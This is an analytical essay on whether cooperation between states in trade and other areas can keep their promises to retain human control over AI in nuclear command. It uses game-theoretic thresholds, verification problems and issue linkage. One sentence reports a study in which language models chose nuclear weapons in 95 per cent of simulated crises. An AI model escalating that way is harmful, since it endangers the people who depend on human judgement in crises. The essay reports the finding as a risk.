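# Whether cooperation in other domains can sustain restraint on AI in nuclear command

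## What has been promised about AI in nuclear command, and why relations between states might matter

Nuclear command is the system of people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends orders to its forces. Military writers often call it NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have declared, in differing words, their support for keeping these weapons under human control, however artificial intelligence (AI) comes to be used around them. This promise is not in any treaty, and no inspectors check whether states keep it. Some analysts conclude that it will last only while the great powers are on tolerable terms, and that cooperation on trade, drugs, climate, space or military contacts helps to sustain it. How much restraint such cooperation can sustain depends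 on what the governments promised.

### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command is a chain of six links: sensors, assessment, advice to the leader, decision, order and launch. In the United States, satellites and radars register a possible missile launch. Officers then have minutes to try to confirm it from several sources and pass their assessment up the command structure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* Advisers set out the options for the president, who has sole authority to use American nuclear weapons under U.S. Department of Defense policy. If the president decides to use them, the order goes to crews, who check that it is genuine before they launch.

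Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. That figure describes the worst case, a large attack with little warning. A president may also wait to respond until after a strike. In its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a public statement of nuclear policy, the Department of Defense wrote that the United States does not rely on launching under attack, and that the most plausible scenarios would leave time for full deliberation.

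Machine learning could be used at every link. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. It estimates whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could flag sensor faults by looking for odd patterns in the readings. Both address the danger of false alarms like the one in 1983, when Soviet satellites signalled an American missile attack. According to ThePrint, the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds, at an angle their unusual orbits exposed them to.

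In assessment, AI could combine satellite, radar and other intelligence faster than analysts can. Agahi cautions that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a genuine threat, which takes political and military context that the system may lack. On advice, the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus of response options that omit the more creative choices. In transmission, AI could help to protect and authenticate the messages that carry an order. The most extreme use is the "dead hand", a system that would launch without any leader's decision. A witness who gave evidence to the UK Parliament granted that some see a deterrent value in such systems, but rejected them because the consequences of an error are too great.

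American practice in 2026 is much more modest than this list. Scharre and Depp (2026) judge in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some nuclear work continues, such as on NC3 cybersecurity.

### Launch decisions and decision support

A state can hold back from AI in nuclear command in two separate ways. It can refuse to let a machine make the launch decision, or it can limit decision support, meaning AI that sorts warning data, assesses threats or suggests options to the humans who decide. A state gives up little by refusing machine launch, since few leaders want to hand over that power. It would give up more by limiting decision support, because militaries hope AI will give them speed and accuracy under time pressure.

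Existing promises mostly concern the decision to launch. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow letting machines launch nuclear weapons, but have made no formal commitment to renounce it. According to RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the 2024 statement by the US and Chinese presidents covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while both countries have been exploring AI in the wider command system. A leader could therefore keep the promise by making the decision personally, even if software had filtered the warning and drafted the list of options.

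The vocabulary makes the boundary harder to find. Under a definition the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012, a human is "in the loop" when a weapon cannot engage a target until an operator has selected and authorised it. A human "on the loop" can only step in to stop an automated action. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) sets out both terms and finds no agreed definitions or constraints for nuclear operations. The 2012 definition suits a weapon that picks targets but fits a warning centre badly, because nobody there engages targets. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* describes a historically broader meaning in nuclear command, covering people who verify and analyse what the systems report, deal with technical faults and make the launch decision. No government has publicly answered questions such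 as whether an officer who approves a machine's assessment in thirty seconds has "verified" it. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) concludes that this lack of shared understanding is holding back the development of common standards.

### The 2022 statements and whether they still stand

Britain was the first nuclear state to make a promise about AI in nuclear command. In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, the UK government promised to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The second phrase leaves room for AI within those systems. The government also encouraged other nuclear states to follow.

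France, the United Kingdom and the United States followed with a joint working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), for a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised to keep "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". In October 2022 the U.S. Department of Defense made a similar commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions ..." to begin or end nuclear use.

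These two texts go further than the British one because they include the word "informing", which on a generous reading also covers warning and assessment. But they require only that a human take part at those stages. They set no limit on what AI may do there, and no minimum for the time the human must have or the quality of the underlying data.

All three governments still hold to the promise, though the American position is complicated. They repeated it jointly in an *Explanation of vote* (2025), while declining to support a United Nations resolution on AI. Pollard (2026), a British defence minister, repeated the British wording almost unchanged in *Nuclear Weapons*, a written answer to Parliament. France cited the joint commitment in its national report to the 2026 NPT conference.

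*U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he planned no new posture review and thought well of the declaratory policy from Donald Trump's first term. That left the status of the 2022 review in doubt, but two months later the administration repeated the human-in-the-loop sentence in its own report to the NPT conference, so the commitment no longer rests on the Biden-era text. Congress has also adopted a policy. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, reproduced in a note to the U.S. Code, declares that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names the validation of communications from command authorities and the principle that carrying out a presidential decision requires positive human action. This section comes closer than the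 other texts to identifying particular steps in nuclear command, but it is a declaration of policy and carries no penalty. The Pentagon has since begun to revise its guidance on nuclear use. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), the changes will give more weight to tactical weapons and limited strikes. This would affect the plans that any AI adviser would draw on, though it is a separate issue from human control.

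The Japan Times (2024) reported that a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia in May 2024 to match the Western declarations. Both have since partly done so. The Arms Control Association records that Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human involvement and judgment play a "decisive role" in its nuclear affairs, but it also opposes writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that the term has no clear legal definition. In addition to the 2024 statement, China wrote in a November 2025 white paper that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control. India has declared that nuclear decisions will remain with humans, and Pakistan supports the principle. Israel and North Korea do not appear on the list.

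### How much force each kind of promise has

A unilateral statement describes a government's own policy. No other state has given anything in return for it, and a later government can normally withdraw it by publishing a new one. A joint political statement creates no legal duty, but it is a promise to another state, which can complain of a breach. A treaty is legally binding, and it usually defines its terms and sets rules for checking compliance and for withdrawal. In the United States, a treaty also requires the Senate's consent, whereas political commitments may need no Senate action, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) explains.

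The British strategy and the American posture review are unilateral. The 2022 working paper is joint, but its sponsors are allies who do not aim nuclear weapons at one another, so it is closer to three national statements than to a bargain between rivals. The 2024 American-Chinese statement is between rivals, but, as the Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* points out, it is not binding. In November 2026, the Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether either country had taken any step to carry it out.

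Another joint statement shows that a political commitment can formally survive a collapse in relations but lose much of its effect. In January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the U.S. Department of Defense judged that Russian nuclear rhetoric and actions undermined the statement. Nobody withdrew it, and the American, Russian and Chinese leaders affirmed the same sentence at their meeting in November 2026.

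A legally binding agreement would not guarantee restraint either. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) stresses how hard it would be to verify an international agreement restricting AI, and recommends that states manage the risk by imposing limits on themselves. Treaties can also expire without a successor, as New START, which capped American and Russian strategic forces, did in February 2026. Perry World House names the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up among the main obstacles to extending the treaty.

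### Two forms of the thesis

Relations between states might matter because the promises are vague and mostly unilateral, and outsiders cannot check them, so each government must rely on its own guess about what the others are doing. The claim that good relations sustain the promises has two versions, which need different evidence.

The strong form of the argument is that restraint on AI in nuclear command fails when great-power relations fail. Several official and expert positions tend towards this view. The U.S. Department of Defense wrote in 2022 that progress on reducing nuclear risks requires reliable partners and "a degree of trust". RSIS calls it unrealistic to expect Washington and Beijing to limit AI in nuclear command, given the state of their relations. Russian officials, when discussing nuclear talks, have called for better American policy towards Russia overall. But these views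 all concern reaching new agreements. A state may still keep to a restraint it has already adopted, even if it cannot negotiate with a rival.

A pattern of states abandoning restraints after a breakdown in relations, with signs that the breakdown was the reason, would support the strong form. Clear cases of restraint lasting through a breakdown would count heavily against it, since it claims that tolerable relations are necessary. The origins of the 2022 promises already fit it poorly, because the three Western governments issued their joint paper five months into the war in Ukraine and condemned Russia in the same document. But this shows only that states will make such declarations when relations are bad. Whether they act on them is much harder to observe, because a breach would consist of software inside a secret system. We also learn little from an unbroken promise if no state has yet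 wanted to break it.

The weak form is that cooperation elsewhere makes restraint more likely to last. IFOR (2022), a pacifist network, published a statement by non-governmental organisations before an NPT conference that applies this idea to disarmament, saying that success in areas such as conflict prevention and climate protection would help. One surviving agreement does not refute the weak form, because the claim is about likelihood. Testing it requires comparing cases with and without cooperation elsewhere. Records of officials keeping a restraint because they feared losing some other benefit, or because another channel had reassured them, would also support it. The weak form would be less plausible if restraint lasted equally well without the other cooperation, or if officials had weighed only the military merits.

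Such comparisons can mislead, because good relations may produce both the promise and the other cooperation without either one supporting the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals are on good terms half the time. In good periods they cooperate on trade 80 per cent of the time and keep a nuclear restraint 90 per cent of the time. In bad periods the figures are 20 and 50 per cent. Suppose also that within each kind of period, trade has no effect on the restraint. An observer who compared periods with and without trade cooperation would still find the restraint holding 82 per cent of the time with it and 58 per cent without it, a gap of 24 points that comes entirely from the state of relations.

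The remedy is to compare cases in which relations were equally good or bad and only the other cooperation differed. If L stands for the restraint lasting, C for cooperation elsewhere and R for the state of relations beforehand, the weak form predicts that

P(L | C, R) > P(L | no C, R).

Relations need to be measured before cooperation begins, because if cooperation works by improving relations, holding later relations constant would hide its effect. The most useful cases are those in which cooperation began or stopped for reasons unconnected with the rivalry, but there are few of them. Nuclear restraint may also lead to cooperation in other domains. The organisations in IFOR's statement argue that steps towards disarmament build trust, which then helps with the world's other problems, so a nuclear promise that comes before a trade or climate agreement may have made that agreement possible.

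## Whether restraint needs any support from outside

Cooperation in other domains can sustain restraint only where some government would otherwise abandon it. A state that does not want a machine to launch its nuclear weapons will keep its promise to prohibit this, even during a trade war or a collapse in climate talks, because it gives up nothing it wants by doing so. Whether restraint needs outside support therefore depends on who would gain by breaking the promise, and on whether anyone else would find out.

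### Why leaders would keep the decision for themselves

A leader who lets a machine make the launch decision gives up the gravest power of the office and creates a new way for a war to start by accident. Herbert Lin of Stanford University writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer make that decision. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, discussed the American-Chinese statement of November 2024 with reporters. In the White House transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he said he did not believe there was an imminent risk of a handover to AI. He was worried about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with significant AI capability could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in those fields. If he was right, the statement did not require either country to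 give up anything it was about to do.

Past failures give leaders practical reasons for caution. In November 1979, a training tape in an operational American command computer set off a false alarm. A realistic training tape supplies the same sensor data as a real attack, so Lin argues that an AI judging from sensor data alone would almost certainly have mistaken the alarm for a real attack. Recognising the mistake required someone who could look beyond the data. Engineers would also struggle to train such a system because there is almost no real-world data on nuclear war.

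Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, add the dangers of hacking and of speed. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but nobody can take back a nuclear strike. Current language models offer little reassurance. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a King's College London study in which models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated international crises.

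None of these reasons depends on relations with a rival. A Chinese leader has just as much reason to distrust a faulty Chinese system when diplomacy is going badly.

### Why a state might automate anyway

The main military motive for automation is fear of a disabling first strike. If an attack killed a country's leaders or cut their communications, the surviving forces might never receive an order to retaliate, and an enemy who expected this would have less reason to hold back. AI could make this fear worse. Lin gives the example of missile submarines, which deter attack because they are hard to find. If AI and better sensors let a rival find them, their owner could no longer count on having forces left after a first strike.

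The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to address this fear. The system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to watch for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If there was none, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz, who describe these steps, call the system semi-autonomous. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, rely on a history by David Hoffman, which describes Perimeter as "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had activated it. The two accounts differ on how much a person had to do at the end, but in both, people had to switch the system on. Perimeter may still be running. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, the commander of Russia's missile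 forces said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty", and a former commander said in 2018 that it had been improved.

Lowther and McGiffin proposed that the United States consider a more ambitious system, in which a president could choose responses in advance and an AI would detect an attack, decide which of the approved responses fitted it, and direct the forces to carry it out. They point out that Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive, whereas a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes, a submarine-launched one about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile perhaps six. Unlike Perimeter, which left the choice of response to people, this system would choose based on its own assessment of the threat. The proposal is hard to reconcile with Lin's remark that no serious proposal exists, unless a president's advance approval counts as the decision.

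The proposal for autonomous nuclear command has had little success. *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Lowther, 2019) acknowledged that the response was "mostly critical", and a reply published by War on the Rocks called the idea "a recipe for disaster". *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), by the same two authors, renewed the proposal. The original article also contains the best argument against it, because it lists other ways to cope with short warning. One is to build forces that can absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways. A president with such forces does not have to decide in six minutes. The article objects that this means accepting many American deaths and a damaged command system, but an automated launch would not stop the incoming missiles either. It is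 valuable because it deters the attack, and sturdier forces would also do that.

### Automation as a way to make threats believable

A state might also automate for offensive purposes. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) imagine Russia invading a country such as Estonia and threatening a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. Ordinarily the threat would be hard to believe, because NATO's retaliation would make the attack suicidal. A computer programmed to launch when NATO aircraft take off would make the threat more believable, because it would launch regardless of the consequences. The Russian leader would be like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel, so that only the other driver can prevent the crash.

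*Delegating Destruction* reports the experiments behind this argument. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In both versions, Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would decide himself whether to launch. In the other, he announced that an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO's attack, and British and American intelligence confirmed that the system was on. Participants then estimated the chance of a Russian nuclear strike if NATO attacked, and said whether they would support the attack.

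| Sample | Design | Perceived chance of a Russian strike | Support for crossing Putin's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | Each read one version | 12.3 points higher with automation | 20% strongly opposed with automation, 10.9% without |
| About 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | Each read one version, in milder wording | Higher with automation | Lower with automation, but not significantly |
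| 117 UK members of Parliament, October 2024 | Each read both versions | About 39% in both | About 9 points lower with automation |

The milder wording left out a sentence telling participants that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. In the first public sample, automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down, as the August article states, but the politicians did not think an automated strike any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or found backing down easier to justify to voters. They also concede that the lack of an effect on credibility makes the incentive to automate "somewhat limited".

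The design limits how far the results apply to real states. In the story, intelligence agencies confirmed that the system existed, while a real target might suspect a bluff. Even with that confirmation, between 42 and 47 per cent of the first sample supported crossing the line. The experiments also measured how targets respond to a threat, not whether any leader would accept the risk of making one. Respondents in the first public sample put the chance of an accidental Russian launch more than 13 points higher under automation. That fear might lead a leader to refuse to build the system, but it might also make a target give in sooner.

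Automation does not seem to provoke much extra backlash. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the study, found that automated threats made the British public more alarmed by Russia, more supportive of military spending and less willing to disarm than vague threats that never mentioned nuclear use. In the first public sample, however, these attitudes did not differ significantly between automated threats and explicit threats that Putin would carry out himself. A government already prepared to make open nuclear threats could therefore expect little extra hostility from automating them.

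### When a promise enforces itself

A simple game shows when a promise needs outside support. In every period, each of two states chooses whether to hold back from some use of AI or break the promise by adopting it. The table gives one state's payoffs, where higher is better. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | Rival holds back | Rival breaches |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
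| State breaches | 5 | 1 |

If the states play once, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by breaching, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other complies and 1 instead of 0 if the other breaches. Both therefore breach and get 1, although both would have got 3 by complying.

Repetition can rescue the promise. Suppose each state holds back until the other breaches, and then never holds back again. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value a state puts on the next period compared with the present one, between 0 and 1. Holding back for ever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). A breach earns 5 now and 1 in every later period, which sums to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

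3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is the immediate gain from a breach, and the denominator is that gain plus the later loss per period. A government that values the next period at least half as much as the present one will keep the promise without any reward or penalty on other issues. Hostile relations could still undermine the promise by lowering δ, because leaders who expect a war soon, or expect the arrangement to collapse anyway, have less reason to protect its future benefits.

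Now suppose that a state that breaches alone gets only 2. If its rival holds back, it does better by holding back too and getting 3, whatever the value of δ. The promise is self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps it without any need for punishment, because breaking it would leave that side worse off.

One weakness remains, because a state that expects its rival to breach still does better by breaching, which is worth 1, than by holding back, which is worth 0. If it puts the chance of a breach at p, holding back is worth 3(1 − p) and breaching is worth 2(1 − p) + p, so holding back is better as long as p is below one half. Suspicion could therefore lead the states to break a promise that neither wants to break. That danger also disappears if a state does better by holding back even when its rival breaches, as it would if holding back alone were worth 1.5 instead of 0.

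### Where the temptation lies

Most governments have no temptation to automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons. A machine that can start a nuclear war endangers the country that builds it, and this remains largely true even if a rival builds one. If China automated its launch decision, the United States would face a greater risk of an accidental Chinese attack. Automating the American decision too would not reduce that risk, and it would add the risk of an accidental American attack.

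The exceptions are a state that fears losing its leadership in a first strike and a state that wants to make threats. For either, breaching alone might be worth more than 3. But the fearful state is tempted by the threat to its forces and leaders, whether or not its rival has automated anything, so the most direct remedy is to reduce that threat. According to Lowther and McGiffin, once Washington learned of Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership, which made activation of the system less likely. That reassurance required no bargain on trade or climate.

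A state that automates nuclear command in order to threaten rivals has to reveal the system, because they can't be frightened by one they don't know about. Its breach would therefore be public, and rivals could respond at once. A state with this motive might still break its promise in a crisis, but it would not do so secretly.

AI that supports decisions is more tempting than AI that makes them, because a leader can benefit from it without giving up the final choice. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in a 2024 speech reported by TechSpot that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us", but also that growing threats and large volumes of sensor data made AI necessary.

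Participants in a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organisation, broadly agreed that AI is already present in parts of nuclear command, mainly in early warning and signals processing (FAS, 2025). Lin cautions that the public does not know how any particular country uses AI there. FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* predicts that US use will grow first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools.

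The prisoner's dilemma applies only if both states would be worse off when both adopt the technology than if neither did, which is doubtful for some uses. If AI reduces false alarms in both Washington and Beijing, both are safer and neither has reason to want restraint. Speakers at the FAS workshop said that logistics and predictive maintenance should pose little risk to stability, and that AI output worries experts less when people have time to check it. Lin likewise considers a use less risky if its results can be compared with known facts. He considers recommending a course of action and judging an enemy's intentions to be among the riskier uses.

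The dilemma is therefore sharpest for tools that assess an attack or propose a response within minutes. A state that adopts them alone may gain an advantage in a crisis, but if its rival adopts them too, each has less time to correct its own errors and more reason to fear a hasty decision by the other. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that the agreement on launch decisions draws attention away from this problem, since AI elsewhere in the system may give leaders false confidence in what they think they know.

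### Why a breach is hard to see

The threshold of 0.5 assumes that each state discovers a breach immediately. A secret breach is more attractive, because it can continue to pay 5 until someone finds it. Let q be the chance of discovery in each period. Suppose that the rival keeps holding back until then, since it would notice the disadvantage only in a crisis. If V is the value of a secret breach, then

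V = 5 + δ[q/(1 − δ) + (1 − q)V].

Restraint holds if V is no higher than the value of restraint, 3/(1 − δ), which requires δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). If discovery is certain, the threshold is again 0.5. It rises to 0.8 if the chance of discovery is 25 per cent per period, and to about 0.91 if the chance is 10 per cent. If discovery is impossible, any government that discounts the future at all will give in to the temptation. A heavier penalty, including one on another issue, would lower these thresholds, but it too would depend on discovery.

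Several features of AI keep q low. Satellites could detect missile tests and the silos and submarines that earlier treaties limited, but they cannot detect software. Inspectors would also learn little by visiting a computer centre. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons material by measuring how far a plant has enriched uranium. Permitted and forbidden computations leave no such physical traces. Inspectors would have to examine the code as it ran, and Lin argues that a determined state could easily disguise the code's purpose, so he calls limits on AI in nuclear command "fundamentally unverifiable".

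Even full access to an AI system might not settle an argument over what it does. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check. Researchers are trying to reverse-engineer neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

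*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Mauricio Baker's view that verification could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on hardware, especially chips, and if governments developed the methods in advance. This approach is more promising for limiting the training of very large models, which takes enormous numbers of chips, than for limiting AI in nuclear command. A warning program may run on computers that the military already owns for other purposes, and counting their chips would not reveal what the computers were doing.

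### Transparency against security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain that even states with nothing to hide usually refuse full inspections, because inspections that reveal whether a state is cheating may also reveal how to attack it. An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of access exposes enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

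Their model has one state that may arm and another that watches it. In each period the first state can pay a cost k to try to acquire a new capability, and it succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the other state still detects it with probability q. In slightly simplified notation, the first state will keep an agreement if

δ[λ + q(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

S is the value the agreement creates compared with its breakdown, and it is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the arming state gains if its new capability works, compared with being caught and punished. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance that cheating is detected, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. Faster or more valuable arming raises that temptation, so the agreement needs closer monitoring.

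In this model, a state that succeeds in arming is always discovered, because it wants to use its new strength in bargaining. That assumption fits automation used to make threats better than it fits decision support, because a state with an improved warning system may prefer to say nothing. Discovery then depends on q alone, and the agreement is harder to sustain.

Coe and Vaynman set aside as "uninteresting" the case in which the first state would not arm even without an agreement. No agreement is needed in that case. For most governments, the promise about launch decisions fits this case, so it can survive without inspectors.

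In the paper's historical cases, which account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over the past two centuries, agreement depended heavily on what was being limited. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed limits on large warships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could count them. They reached no agreement on aircraft, partly because civilian factories could switch to military production. Britain also opposed inspections because they would have revealed how poorly armed it was. Proposals for a freeze on American and Soviet missiles failed in 1964, but the SALT I talks succeeded after satellites had improved. In the 1980s, negotiators on intermediate-range missiles gave up on inspections anywhere at any time. They settled on limited access and a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted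 ones.

Nuclear command is about the hardest case under this theory. According to Coe and Vaynman, monitoring must be more intrusive when a capability is small, quick to deploy or similar to civilian technology, and software is all of these. Civilian uses add a further problem because states want to restrain military competition without limiting valuable civilian technology, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception*. Inspections also become more dangerous as more other secrets are kept in the same place. An inspector might learn enough about how a warning system weighs its sensors to deceive it, or enough about the path of a launch order to block it.

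Iraq shows how far a government will go to protect secrets of this kind. The office that Saddam Hussein had assigned to conceal weapons programmes also handled his personal security, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. He obstructed inspections of that office and of his palaces even after he had suspended the programmes. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

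Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could inspect a state and report only whether it was complying. But the United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspectors in Iraq, and any nuclear power would remember that. Controls built into chips could instead monitor computations as they happen and block forbidden ones. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* discusses such mechanisms as a way to verify international agreements. In nuclear command, however, a state would have to trust that a device acceptable to its rival could not disable its deterrent during a war.

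That leaves each state's own intelligence, gathered from spies, intercepted messages, and whatever contractors and officials let slip. These sources can work, but not reliably. Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. Discovering a forbidden program inside a rival's warning centre could take similar luck, and a government tempted to run one would know that it might never be found.

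## Punishing a breach on one issue by withdrawing cooperation on another

A state tempted to break a promise about AI in nuclear command has little to fear if the only penalty is that its rival stops keeping the promise too. The rival can increase the penalty by threatening to withdraw something else the state values, such as market access. Conconi (2018), in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, calls this enforcement linkage, in which a violation in one area brings sanctions in another. It differs from bargaining over several issues at once, which concerns how states reach an agreement rather than how they keep it. The threat can sustain a promise that would otherwise fail, but it also makes that promise depend on what happens on the other issue.

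### Firms that meet in several markets

Economists first worked out the theory for companies. Rival firms that keep their prices high are in a similar position to states that hold back from a weapon, since each would gain by abandoning restraint while the other maintained it. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, asked when competing in several markets makes such collusion easier. A firm that cuts its price in one market may face a price war in all of them. In some markets, the threat of a price war is more than enough to stop firms from cutting prices. Economists call the surplus slack enforcement power, and firms can use it to sustain high prices in markets where the threat would otherwise be too weak.

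In a simple case from Thomas (1998), *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, two firms with the same costs sell identical products and can keep prices high only if their discount factor δ is at least 0.5. In a second market they discount each period by δ², as if it were twice as long, so δ must be at least 0.71 there. If a price cut in either market starts a price war in both, the condition for high prices in both becomes δ + δ² ≥ 1, which holds when δ is at least about 0.62. McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, made the general point that players who link several simultaneous prisoner's dilemmas can cooperate in games where cooperation would be irrational in isolation.

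Bernheim and Whinston also proved an irrelevance result, which Conconi restates for governments. Linking issues gains nothing if the governments are alike, the issues are alike, and the payoffs on one issue do not depend on the other. A state that expects punishment on both issues will cheat on both if it cheats at all, so the temptation grows as fast as the penalty. For example, two copies of the earlier AI game together pay 6 for cooperation, 10 for cheating and 2 after a breakdown, so δ must still be at least (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5. Linking AI restraint to another promise therefore helps only if that promise is easier to keep, which would rule out one that is equally tempting to break, perhaps one about hacking.

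### What trade can add to AI restraint

Suppose two states trade with each other and also hold back from a tempting use of AI, such as software that proposes a response to an attack within minutes. On trade, each gets 6 per period while both keep their markets open, 7 in a period when it alone cheats by raising barriers, and 1 per period once trade has broken down. These numbers are invented, as before. The last column of the table applies the earlier threshold formula, which *Multigame contact and cooperation* (Montez, Laferrière and colleagues, 2021) gives in general form. For trade, the threshold is (7 − 6)/(7 − 1).

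| | Both cooperate | One state cheats | After breakdown | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI restraint alone | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Trade alone | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1/6, about 0.17 |
| Both, linked | 9 | 12 | 2 | 0.3 |

A government with δ = 0.4 would break a promise of restraint on AI alone, because restraint is worth 3/(1 − 0.4) = 5 and a breach about 5.67. On trade alone, cooperation is worth 10 and cheating about 7.67, a surplus of 2.33 that exceeds the 0.67 shortfall on AI. If a breach on either issue ends cooperation on both, cooperation is worth 15 and the best available breach, cheating on both issues at once, is worth about 13.33, so the government keeps both promises.

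The same link does damage if governments are more impatient. At δ = 0.25, AI restraint falls short by 1.33 and trade has only 0.67 to spare. A government that expects any breach to end cooperation on both issues will cheat on both immediately, so the link destroys trade that would have survived without it. Montez and colleagues think casual readers of the theory may miss this. Governments should keep the issues separate whenever δ lies between the threshold for the easier issue and the pooled threshold, here between 1/6 and 0.3.

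The pooled condition must also hold for each state. Suppose one state finds other suppliers and customers, so that open trade with its rival is worth only 3 per period and cheating on it is worth 4. Its pooled threshold rises to 3/7, about 0.43. At δ = 0.4 it would break the AI promise, even though its rival values the trade as much as before. A government that reduces its dependence on a rival's market therefore also reduces the rival's leverage over what it does in nuclear command.

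### What the other issue loses

The example assumes that the surplus on trade would otherwise go unused. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, drops that assumption. In this model, governments set tariffs and pollution taxes, and they cooperate as far as the threat of retaliation allows. If the two policies affect welfare separately, as tariffs on cars and rules on whaling do, linkage increases cooperation on the issue where it was harder to enforce and reduces it on the other.

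A deeper trade deal shows why. Suppose it gives each state 7 per period, but gives 11 to a state that cheats. On its own, the deal needs a δ of 0.4, so our government can just sustain it. Linked to AI restraint, it needs 6/14, or about 0.43, which is more than our government has. The states can have AI restraint only if they return to the shallower trade deal, worth 6. Each then gains 2 per period on AI and loses 1 on trade, which is an improvement overall. But the exporters who wanted the deeper deal are worse off, and Limão warns that people in their position may block the change.

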